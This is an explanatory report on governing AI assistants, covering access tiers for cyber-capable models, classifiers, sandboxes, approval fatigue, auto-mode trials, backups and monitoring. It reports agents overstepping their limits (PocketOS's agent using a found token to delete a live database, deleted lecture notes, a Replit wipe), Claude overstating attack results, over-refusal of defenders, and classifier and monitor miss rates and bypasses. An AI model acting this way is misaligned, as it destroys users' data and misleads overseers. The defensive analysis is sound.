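A defender with only Blue approval gets the same safeguards from GPT-6.2 Astra as any other customer. In August OpenAI offered both Blue and Red to approved individuals and organisations, but by November individuals could apply only for Blue, though a few had Red as an exception. The Next Web pointed out in August that the Preparedness Framework rates capability and does not determine who gets access. OpenAI decides that separately, and a customer cannot get approval by signing a contract or buying more.

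After a software team is approved for Daybreak, an administrator still has to enable it for particular users or projects, and a programmer using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, then has to switch it on in the app. Customers may use Daybreak only for internal work, so a product company that builds a coding assistant on OpenAI's models cannot simply pass its approval on to its own customers. OpenAI runs a partner programme for outward-facing services, but a customer organisation that wants the looser safeguards normally has to apply in its own name.

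### Anthropic's Mythos and Fable

Anthropic started with a much smaller group. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at finding and exploiting flaws for general release, and offered it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* put their number at about 40. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* counted nearly 50, including Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, and reported that Anthropic later invited about 150 more, among them power, water and healthcare organisations. Anthropic chose partners by how much damage an attack on their code could do. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model.

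On 9 June Anthropic released one underlying model as two products. Claude Mythos 5 went to organisations that already had the preview, with some safeguards lifted. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers that flag requests involving cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (training a copy of a model on its answers). Flagged requests normally go to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. In CNA's *Anthropic rolls out public version of Mythos without cybersecurity capability*, Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, gives the example of a student who asks for help finding flaws in a software package and gets an answer from Opus. A volunteer who maintains the package could get the same treatment for the same request.

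According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the newsletter *The Batch*, customers can choose a refusal instead of the fallback, and users see a message when Opus takes over. At first, when a request to Fable concerned building advanced AI, Anthropic reduced the quality of the answer without telling the user. After developers objected strongly, Anthropic changed the system so that it refuses or falls back openly. The developers had a practical reason to object, because a team that has measured a model's error rate cannot rely on that figure if a degraded version may be answering. Firms should record which model produced each piece of work.

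*Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reports that at least 95% of Fable sessions in Anthropic's early data ran entirely on Fable. iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* likewise reports that classifiers triggered in under 5% of sessions. This vendor figure is a poor guide to any particular customer's rate, because a tax lawyer may never trigger a classifier while a security engineer may do so daily. It also doesn't separate attempted misuse from honest work, so it gives neither the miss rate nor the false-alarm rate. In *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, Penn told Axios that Anthropic had been "deliberately more conservative" at launch and expected fewer fallbacks on harmless requests over time. A software team can get a more useful figure by running a week of its own tasks and counting the fallbacks.

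On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access over national security risks. Two weeks later it let Mythos 5 return to more than 100 American companies and institutions, according to *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 returns as US clears access* (2026). Fable 5 was still restricted at that point (Constantin, 2026, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*), so the version with fewer filters came back first. Officials may have trusted a list of known users more than a set of classifiers, or they may have put cyber defence first.

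### What trials of request classifiers found

The best-documented trials come from Anthropic and mostly concern chemical weapons, which few lawyers or programmers ask about. Sharma, Tong, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, wrote rules describing permitted and forbidden content, used a model to generate examples from them, and trained one classifier to screen requests and another to screen answers. In more than 3,000 hours, none of the 183 outsiders invited to break an early version found one method that got detailed answers to all ten test questions, but this version refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

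The team tested an improved version on 10,000 software-generated prompts designed to defeat safeguards. The prompts succeeded 86% of the time against the unprotected model and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers. In 5,000 real conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, an increase small enough to be chance, and the system used 23.7% more computing power. Anthropic opened the system to the public as a challenge in February 2025, and within a week four people had beaten all eight levels. The 4.4% therefore applies only to a fixed set of prompts, and determined people could still get through.

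A newer version interferes less with honest users. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that screens exchanges using little compute and passes only suspicious ones to a second classifier that uses more. The paper reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody got answers to all eight target questions as detailed as an unprotected model's. These are still the developer's own figures, although many of the attackers in the earlier trial were outsiders.

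Cybersecurity is harder for classifiers to handle. A refusal rate of 0.05% would mean 500 refusals in a million exchanges, while Anthropic's figure for Fable would allow up to 50,000 interrupted sessions in a million. The units differ, and Fable's classifiers cover several subjects, but the gap suggests how much more legitimate work a filter can interrupt when it covers a subject that ordinary customers often discuss.

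In August, OpenAI reported how often its models completed a test set of advanced cybersecurity requests, such as developing chains of exploits (working attacks on software flaws). GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with its normal safeguards and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue, which removes the outside filter. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3% and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Removing the filter made almost no difference to these requests because Sol's training still made it decline. Blue should make more difference to less aggressive work, but OpenAI gave no comparable rate for that.

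Whether each of those refusals is correct depends on who made the request. The 98% of requests that Sol declined under Blue are false alarms if an authorised tester made them, and the 95% that GPT-5.6-Cyber completed are misses if a thief did. OpenAI designed the test to show that the model had become more useful to vetted customers, but the results also show how much now depends on the vetting. Neither company gives separate figures for legal work, so a criminal defence firm has to find out for itself how often a filter mistakes its questions for a client's plans.

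### The case against gates, and the replies

Refusing defenders can also reduce safety, because they may leave open holes they would otherwise have found. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI's looser tiers help only people who pass verification. In August, OpenAI's troubleshooting page said that applicants could not retry or appeal after a failed verification, and that support staff could neither change the result nor explain it. OpenAI had also removed Blue access from some individuals because of a fault in its own verification process. It apologised and invited them to reapply, but did not promise to restore their access. Such errors are hard to avoid in a programme with thousands of members, which is a good reason to allow appeals.

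Approved members also give up some privacy. In late October OpenAI began telling Blue members with personal accounts that it would use their sessions to improve its models, even if they had opted out of sharing. Some feared that OpenAI would train models that competed with their own businesses. Fouad Matin, a safety lead at OpenAI, told CyberScoop that members could still opt out of training and that OpenAI would use the data only to prevent abuse. The distinction between training and preventing abuse is reasonable, but members have to trust OpenAI's account of how it uses the data.

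Critics also have grounds to say that gates favour large companies. The first organisations that OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) lists include Bank of America, Citi, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase and Morgan Stanley, along with large security vendors. Matin told Axios in April that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, and OpenAI lets individuals apply for Blue. OpenAI's *Daybreak* says the company also offers defenders $1 billion in credits, but these pay for use and don't admit anyone to Red. Anthropic's reason for starting with organisations whose failure would hurt the most people is stronger, since somebody has to go first and an attack on a power company can affect a whole region. It is less convincing as a permanent rule, because small software teams also write code that many people depend on.

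Anyone who steals a verified user's login gains all of that user's permissions. This is why OpenAI requires GPT-6 Cyber users to log in with security keys, which a fake login page cannot copy, and to connect from approved network addresses. A firm can reduce the risk further by giving only a few named people the less restricted tier, since each extra account is another one to steal. Someone who takes over an unlocked computer may still pass all these checks, and the firm and the provider then depend on noticing unusual behaviour.

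Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have no access controls, and users can strip out their trained refusals. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* relays TechCrunch's report that some researchers feel Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use such models. In February, OpenAI predicted that open-weight models with strong cyber skills would soon be widely available, and used this to argue for reaching defenders first. Restricting access can delay attackers as long as the restricted model is clearly better than anything they can download. Once a downloadable model can do the same work, the restrictions mainly inconvenience honest users, so providers should lift them from older capabilities as open models catch up.

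### Could a lawyer's licence open a tier?

The OpenAI and Anthropic tiers described above are for security work, and neither company offers an equivalent for lawyers. Unlike security researchers, lawyers have a public register of who may practise and a regulator that can revoke their licences. A provider could check a name against the register in seconds. A verified lawyer might then ask how an investment fraud worked, or what a piece of seized malware does, without triggering a classifier.

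A licence shows that someone may practise law, but not why they are making a request. Registers are public, so an impostor can copy a name and number, and the provider would still need an identity check to tie the licence to the account. Requiring a licence would also exclude people who represent themselves, as well as the paralegals and trainees who do much legal work. Vetting the whole firm would solve the problem for its staff, but it would bring back the advantage of large firms over sole practitioners.

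Applying for access could also be difficult for lawyers. OpenAI asks Daybreak applicants which defensive workflows they want the model to support. A defence lawyer may be unable to explain why she needs a capability without revealing something about her client. Making monitoring a condition of access would worsen this problem, because the provider would be watching confidential work.

A licence tier would be most useful if it relaxed few restrictions. Defence lawyers mostly need explanations of what happened, and they seldom need working malware or a recipe for a poison. After checking a lawyer's licence and identity, a provider could relax the classifiers that react to the subject of a question, while still refusing instructions that would let someone commit the crime. In the few cases that depend on running an attack, an expert witness with Daybreak approval could run it. Before building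 such a tier, a provider should measure how often its classifiers interrupt lawyers, since better classifiers might make the tier unnecessary.

### Roles and information barriers inside the firm

A provider's tier determines what the model will do for a firm. The firm still has to decide which of its people may use each capability and which of its documents the assistant may open for them. Firms usually assign capabilities by role. Associates might get the research tool, the litigation support team might get the connection to the evidence database, and one trained specialist might get permission to invite outsiders into a data room. OpenAI recommends the same approach for Daybreak, telling administrators to leave it off in the workspace's default settings and enable it only for a designated role.

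A law firm cannot set access by role alone, because two associates with the same job may have to be kept apart. Suppose a lawyer joins from a firm where she defended a drug company that her new firm is suing. The ABA's model rules let the new firm keep the case if it screens her from it promptly, gives her no part of the fee and notifies her former client in writing, though some states are stricter. The screen is an information barrier, or ethical wall, that bars her from the case documents and from discussing the case with colleagues. Firms also build barriers between teams that act for competing clients.

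Before AI, a barrier had to stop people from opening files. An assistant that searches the whole firm's files can reveal a file's contents across the barrier without anyone opening it, for example by drawing on the drug company case to answer a general question about product liability. The safest design has the assistant search with the permissions of the person asking. Each search includes that person's identity, and the document store sends the model only the passages that person may see. In a riskier design, the assistant searches with a master login that can open everything and is instructed to withhold forbidden documents. The model has then already read those documents and can reveal them if it misunderstands an instruction.

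Even with the safer design, copies can cause leaks. Many products build an index, a searchable copy of the firm's documents. If the index updates its permissions only once a night, a new barrier may not apply there for several hours. An associate on the case may save the assistant's summary in a general folder, where the barrier no longer covers it. Saved conversations, shared project spaces and any memory the assistant keeps between sessions need the same restrictions as the files. A firm that trains a model on its past work cannot later apply a barrier to individual documents within the model, so it should keep restricted matters out of the training data.

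Some firms leave most documents open to all staff. This was tolerable when people had to know where to look, but an assistant can find a forgotten salary list or a partner's draft complaint in response to a vague question. A firm should review its general permissions before connecting the assistant, and should deny access by default to any matter under an information barrier.

The firm can test a barrier by placing an invented document containing a unique phrase in a restricted matter, signing in as a screened lawyer and asking the assistant about the document in several ways. The assistant should return neither the phrase nor the document's title, because a title alone can reveal that a deal exists. The firm should repeat the test whenever the vendor changes how the search works, and soon after putting up any new barrier, when an outdated index is most likely to expose the document.

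## Limiting what the assistant can do without asking

An associate who may open a client's file can usually also edit, email or delete it, and an assistant that works with her permissions can do the same. To limit what the assistant does without asking, the customer organisation has to choose which files, credentials and networks it can access, which backups it cannot access, and whether it runs in an isolated environment. The organisation also has to decide which actions need approval and who or what approves them. The choices about access come first because they still limit the assistant even when it misreads an instruction and nobody is watching.

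### Files, credentials and networks

Security engineers follow a rule called least privilege, which gives each person or program only the access its current task needs. An agent that renumbers the pages of lecture notes needs access to one folder. An agent that fixes a failing test needs access to one repository and a way to download the packages the program depends on. The team can block every other network address, which also limits where the agent could send the company's data.

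Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that let a program log in to a service. They are hard to control because developers leave old ones in files all over their machines and forget about them. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* describes an example from April 2026. It is by Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. The company's agent, the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work on a test copy of the system when a login failed. The agent found a token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live database, which took nine seconds. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it could be used to delete anything.

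In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab of the hosting company Railway confirms the main facts, but he and Crane disagree about whether PocketOS could have prevented the deletion. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab wrote that narrower tokens existed, but that the steps for creating a token did not make this option obvious. Either way, knowing why the token was created did not tell PocketOS what it permitted. A team can avoid this problem by listing every token on the machines where agents run, checking what each one allows, and replacing broad tokens with ones that cover a single project and expire soon.

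PocketOS also had written rules against running destructive commands unasked, and the agent broke them. Crane published the agent's own list of the rules it had violated, but a model writes such a list on request, so it is weak evidence of why the agent acted. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compared the security rules that developers write in Claude Code's instruction files with the permission controls that the software enforces. An automated count found that the controls could cover 16.6% of the rules, and human annotators' labels suggest a lower share. Permission patterns can't enforce a rule such as "never commit secrets" because they don't inspect what a file contains. A team can turn some of its written rules into enforced settings, but many of the rest need other tools, such as a scanner that looks for passwords in code.

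### Sandboxes

A sandbox is an isolated environment, such as a virtual machine, that contains only the files and network connections someone has put there. An agent can delete everything inside it without harming the developer's own machine. But if the sandbox holds a live credential and can reach the service that accepts it, the agent can still do damage through that service.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance. Each new capability needs configuring, and any task that needs access to the network or host machine breaks the isolation. Developers who tire of configuring sandboxes and answering prompts can switch off the permission checks, which leaves them with no protection.

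Law firms can get much of the benefit more simply by having the assistant work on a copy of the matter's folder, without access to email or the original documents. A lawyer then moves the finished work across. This takes a few minutes per task and suits long jobs that nobody watches, such as summarising 200 leases. It works less well for short edits, because the lawyer has to keep track of two versions.

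### Which actions need approval

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about permission requests. The practitioners' decisions depended on the scope and risk of the action, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent, and where it was running. They were more comfortable with limited, low-risk access, and stricter about sensitive data, privileged access, destructive actions and anything outside the task.

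Claude Code sorts actions similarly in auto mode, where an action classifier replaces most permission prompts. Reading and searching files need no check because they change nothing. Edits inside the project folder need none either, because the developer can review and reverse them later. Almost everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, requests to websites and changes to files elsewhere. The classifier's standard rules block irreversible deletions, weakened security settings, the use of credentials the agent happened to find, and changes to shared systems that skip review. Teams can add actions that the classifier must block even when the user asks for them.

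When a person has to approve an action, the prompt needs to show what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble between agents and users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80, the user had allowed actions to run without prompts, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative; some reports fell into both groups. Prompts typically showed the command but not its effect on the files. A request to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains. A prompt such as "This will delete 214 files, 3 of which have no other copy" would give the developer a basis for deciding.

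Salerno and colleagues also recommend letting users reject a whole approach as well as a single action. Otherwise a developer who refuses one deletion may be asked to approve another that would do the same harm. They warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the user may be approving out of fatigue.

### Who or what approves

People who have to approve every command soon stop reading the requests, which is known as approval fatigue. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) describes two hypothetical safeguards for the same coding agent. One asks the developer for approval five times, and the other asks hundreds of times. By the three-hundredth request, the developer clicks "approve" by reflex and lets a harmful action through, so asking more often can make a safeguard less safe.

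According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. This does not prove that they are careless, because most commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. Users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, which suggests that they look harder at plans than at commands, though they may also reject a safe plan because they prefer another. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks off, and 49.5% of active command-line users have written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking.

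*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often than newcomers but also interrupted the agent more often. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching the work as a whole.

An action classifier approves or blocks the assistant's actions in place of the user. Claude Code's classifier works in two stages. The first makes a quick decision and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second reasons about the same material at greater length and can clear it. In Anthropic's test on 10,000 real actions by agents its staff used, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two together blocked 0.4%, or about 40. Adding the second stage also let more harmful actions through.

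The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so a plausible excuse cannot influence its decision. When it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system goes back to asking the user for approval. If no user is present, it stops the agent.

Anthropic introduced auto mode as an option in March 2026. Its *Auto mode for Claude Code* said that some risky actions could still get through and recommended using the mode in isolated environments. On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, except for people who had already chosen a different setting. By 12 November, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan. Unattended runs launched from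 a script and the configuration for American health data still started in manual mode.

### Anthropic's trial of people and the classifier

Anthropic based the August change largely on a controlled coding study, for which it hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers worked in a specially built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which did not run in either case.

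The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier stopped 937 (89.0%). Anthropic also reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and that testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. The published figures are consistent, since subtracting these from the respective totals gives 137 commands that both stopped in each case. Neither stopped the remaining 110.

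| | Classifier stopped it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the classifier and a human tester would have blocked 943 commands (89.6%), only 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier alone. If the testers' misses had been unrelated to the classifier's, the testers would have stopped about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. They stopped 6, so they did worse on the commands where a second check would have helped most.

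Fatigue explains only part of the testers' poor result. The share of dangerous commands they blocked fell to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat, so asking less often would have helped them. But even early in a session, they blocked only about 17%.

The second piece of evidence comes from real sessions in May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model rated how much harm each session contained and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm meant damage to a live system, such as deleted rows in a production database, or worse. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

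### How far to trust the results

Anthropic designed and published the study, and the company benefits commercially when customers let agents run for longer. The gap is large enough that bias in the design probably doesn't explain all of it. However, the testers had no reason to protect the project they were working on, and they may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in an artificial environment could do real damage. A developer might read a command more carefully if it would delete her own work.

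The production comparison covers real projects, but users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may do different work or take fewer risks. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, so they don't show how often an ordinary session ends in harm. If the safety systems flag harmless sessions more readily in auto mode, the share of flagged sessions with serious harm will be lower in that mode even if the two modes are equally dangerous.

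Both comparisons measured the classifier against typical users, and a careful reviewer would do better than those users did. Anthropic says that auto mode does not replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure, and still recommends that people check major changes to live systems. The trial also did not report a false-alarm rate for either the testers or the classifier.

The classifier's miss rate varies widely with the cases. In Anthropic's first tests, an early version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true rate for such actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside test on deliberately ambiguous tasks,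 where permitted and forbidden targets were close together. In that test, the classifier missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped and blocked about 20% of the harmless ones.

| Harmful actions in the test | Tester | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 generated attempts to send data outside | Anthropic | 5.7% |
| 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | Anthropic, through a research vendor | 11.0% |
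| 52 real cases of an agent overstepping | Anthropic | 17% |
| Synthetic attacks in real coding sessions | Apollo Research, working with Anthropic | 12%, then 7% after changes |
| 142 oversteps on ambiguous tasks | Outside researchers | 81% |

The five tests used different versions and can't be used to rank those versions, but the classifier seems to do best when a command is obviously dangerous and worst when it has to judge whether a vague request covers the command. Developers can help by making specific requests, such as "Delete the three local branches I merged last week" instead of "clean up the old branches".

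The commands in the main trial were accidents staged by the researchers. An attacker might instead hide instructions in a web page that the agent will read, a method known as prompt injection. Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to try 72 such scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even with permission checks off, so the models' training accounted for nearly all the resistance, and the test could show little about the classifier.

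In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that the classifier is better than constant prompts, but notes that 11% of the planted commands would still have run and asks for independent confirmation of the claims about prompt injection. Later that month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a successful attack, which Willison (2026) describes in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*. Rehberger advises running unattended agents in a sandbox, restricting their network access, monitoring them, and keeping login keys and home folders out of their reach.

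Research outside Anthropic also gives little reason to rely on users' approval. Salerno and colleagues summarise an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Some approved actions one by one, some relied on a model's review, and others wrote policies in advance. The policies blocked the least overreach, and a person had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions at the time.

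For routine coding, a software team can reasonably let the classifier approve actions and save human approval for the few that could do lasting harm. Even fresh reviewers miss most dangerous commands shown as ordinary prompts, so requests for human approval should look different. A separate screen could show the system and data affected and how to undo the change, and a second engineer could confirm it.

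### Backups the agent cannot reach

Railway stored PocketOS's backups in the same volume as the database, so one command seemed to delete both. The most recent copy Crane could restore was three months old. That Saturday morning, rental customers arrived to collect cars and found that his clients had no record of them. He spent the day helping clients rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

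Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Railway had recovered the data by 27 April, three days after the deletion. Railway keeps off-site copies in case of disasters such as a data centre failure, but PocketOS could not restore from them itself, and for more than 30 hours Railway could not say whether recovery was possible. Customers could not have counted on recovery. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, another customer reported a volume deleted through the same interface on 13 April, and a Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent. Railway already kept volumes deleted through its dashboard for 48 hours. After the PocketOS incident, it extended that delay to deletions by other software and began delaying the deletion of backups too.

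William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, lost less and recovered it much more easily. In November 2026 he asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes and went to lunch. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* reports that he returned to a message from Claude saying that it had accidentally deleted his final syllabus for the autumn and a year's worth of class notes. NDTV's *Professor Asked Claude For Help. It Deleted His Lecture Notes Instead* reports that he restored everything from his Dropbox version history.

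Baude could restore his files because Dropbox kept old versions separately from the folder the agent was working in. A synchronised folder without version history would not have helped, since a deletion on the laptop also deletes the copy online. If the agent had worked on a copy of the notes, Baude would not have needed to recover anything.

@IT, a Japanese technology site, describes a case from December 2025 in which Claude Code, asked to tidy up packages in an old repository, permanently erased a user's entire home folder. In another case, an agent on the coding platform Replit wiped a live database of more than 1,200 records during a freeze on changes, although the user had told it eleven times to change nothing. Amazon's coding agent Kiro, working with an operator's permissions, deleted a live environment in order to rebuild it, and a cost-reporting service was down for 13 hours in one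 Chinese region. These reports are too few and too selective to show how often this happens, but in each case the agent had permission to destroy something that its task did not require it to touch.

A backup needs a separate login that the agent does not have, and should be stored in a different account or with a different company from the original. Restoring a backup loses any work done since it was made, so a booking system needs copies every few minutes, while a syllabus may need one a day. The team also has to practice restoring the backup, because an untested one may be incomplete. A code repository's history does not back up edits until they are committed (saved to it).

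### What doubled output asks of reviewers

Claude Code lets agents edit project files freely because a person can review the edits afterwards. That reasoning depends on someone doing the review, usually a colleague who reads the pull request. Anthropic reports that auto mode users at its business customers ship about 25% more pull requests, so removing prompts also gives reviewers more work.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The company reached the target in the tenth month. Each active developer opened 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, compared with 21.2 a month in early 2025. Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers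 grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled.

The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share on which a reviewer wrote a comment, a rough sign of real scrutiny, fell from about 39% to 21%, while silent approvals stayed near half. The share that AI reviewed rose from 19% to 84%.

The percentages understate the change because the number of pull requests tripled. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, about 11 had no human review. By April 2026 there were 310 for every earlier 100, and about 99 of them had no human review, nine times as many as before. Reviewers commented on about 65, up from 39, but would have needed to comment on about 121 to keep the same share. The typical pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61.

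So far the company has seen no sudden fall in code quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change stayed flat, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. But He and colleagues point out that these measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. The company also had generous AI budgets and many new repositories, and developers chose when to adopt the tools, so other companies should not expect the same gain.

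Open-source projects show a similar strain where automation is heaviest. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI-related repositories from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, much as they had in early 2024. For accounts that ran fleets of agents, the rate had fallen from about 50% to below 30%. People generally reviewed pull requests written with AI less often than others, but that gap disappeared when the analysis weighted contributors, so heavy automation by a few accounts seems to matter more than whether AI wrote the code.

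He et al. advise companies to plan review capacity as carefully as output, with targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly. A team can decide in advance which changes need a person's review, such as login and payment code, and which can go through on an AI review alone, such as documentation updates. If the queue for human review keeps growing, the agents should produce less until the reviewers catch up. Counting merged pull requests won't reveal the problem, because the count includes changes approved without comment as well as those reviewed carefully.

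### Actions to reserve for a lawyer

AI assistants for lawyers have fewer dangerous commands than coding agents, but most of those commands reach people outside the firm and cannot be undone. The assistant can do all the preparation and leave the last step to a lawyer.

| Reserved action | Why it needs a lawyer | What the assistant may prepare |
|---|---|---|
| File a document with a court or registry | The first version stays on the record | The document and forms, ready to file |
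| Send anything outside the firm, including drafts and links to folders | The recipient cannot unread it, and the client may lose the right to keep it confidential | The message, with recipients and attachments listed |
| Sign a document, accept terms or agree to a deadline | It can bind the client | A final version with every change since the lawyer last read it |
| Admit an outsider to a data room or evidence database | The outsider can start reading at once | A list of names and proposed permissions |
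| Delete or overwrite client documents | The firm may have a duty to preserve them as evidence | A list of proposed deletions |
| Pay money from a client's account | The money may not come back | The payment instruction |

A firm should enforce the list through permissions. If the assistant has permission to draft emails but not send them, a misunderstood instruction cannot lead it to send a settlement offer. Court filing logins should stay with the lawyers who use them and out of any file the assistant can open. The firm can also hold outgoing emails for a few minutes, a short version of Railway's 48-hour delay, so that a lawyer who notices a wrong recipient can cancel.

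Nobody appears to have published a measurement of approval fatigue among lawyers. In October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Lawyers may be among the users, but Anthropic's published data covers only Claude Code. The testers' 13.6% doesn't apply to lawyers either, because a coder may see dozens of short prompts in an hour, whereas a lawyer approves fewer, longer documents and puts her own name on the result.

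Some evidence suggests that lawyers' approval can also become a formality. Techdirt describes a California dispute over visits to a dog in which one side cited invented cases. The other side's lawyer copied the citations into a proposed order without checking them, and the court signed it. Both the lawyer and the judge had professional reasons to check, though one case doesn't show how often this happens. The law students in the default-judgment trial also accepted some of their assistant's mistakes.

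A firm can measure how often its own reviewers miss errors by disabling the final send and planting errors, such as a wrong recipient or a changed settlement figure, in some of the documents awaiting approval. The partner in charge should know which documents contain errors, and the reviewers should not. Twenty planted errors give only a rough estimate. If reviewers miss eight, their true miss rate could be from about 20% to 60%. The firm should repeat the test late in the day and near deadlines, when a tired lawyer is most likely to press "send".

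## Watching for misuse and for agents that exceed their instructions

An approval covers one action at a time. Nobody would stop a paralegal from asking the assistant to summarise a client's file. But if she summarises the files of forty clients she has never worked for in the week before she leaves the firm, somebody should ask why. Monitoring can find such patterns, as well as harmful actions that got through approval. Most monitoring happens after the action, so it mainly limits how long the harm continues.

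### From a log entry to a closed account

Monitoring starts with a log of what users and agents did. For each session (one continuous piece of work with the assistant), a useful log records the account or key that opened it, the network address, the model, the user's requests, and every command the agent ran, with its result. The agent's own summary cannot replace the list of commands. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that Claude, which attackers used to break into companies, often overstated what it had found and sometimes claimed to have login details that did not work. An investigator who read only those claims could have counted break-ins that never happened.

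Software then scores each session for signs of harm, usually in stages to save computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the system that monitors the company's models during internal training and testing. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events.

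Some misuse shows only when the provider compares many sessions. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese app studio whose dating apps matched users with AI personas posing as people. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 personas talking with at least 25,000 people. The model's instructions read like ordinary role-play, and no single exchange showed that the studio was deceiving its users for money. Cross-session monitoring, the automated analysis of stored activity for patterns across requests, can also link accounts. In Bangladesh, one person rotated through 29 accounts to write fake political news, so closing any one of them would have achieved little.

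When the score is high enough, the system sends an alert to a person. OpenAI aims to send the alert within 30 minutes of its system finding something of concern. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the alert pages the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to show that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. An agent could keep working for about an hour after the system first detects a problem. The PocketOS agent deleted a database in nine seconds, so a team also needs checks that run before the agent acts.

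The reviewer has to decide whether the user or the agent caused the problem. If a programmer asked for a password stealer, the provider should act against her account. If her agent went looking for passwords on its own, the team should cut the agent's permissions, because closing her account would punish her for something she didn't ask for.

A provider can also act on an account in stages. When Anthropic detects signs that someone is reselling access or working from an unsupported country, it can ask the user to verify their identity, and it bans accounts that fail. An identity check takes an honest user a few minutes, so a provider can ask for one on weaker evidence than a ban would require. After a serious alert, the organisation also has to contain the damage as part of incident response.

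### What the provider and the customer can each notice

If one group uses a provider's model to attack thirty companies, the provider may see all thirty attacks, while each company sees only the attack on itself. But when an agent deletes a folder, the provider's logs look much the same whether or not the developer wanted it deleted.

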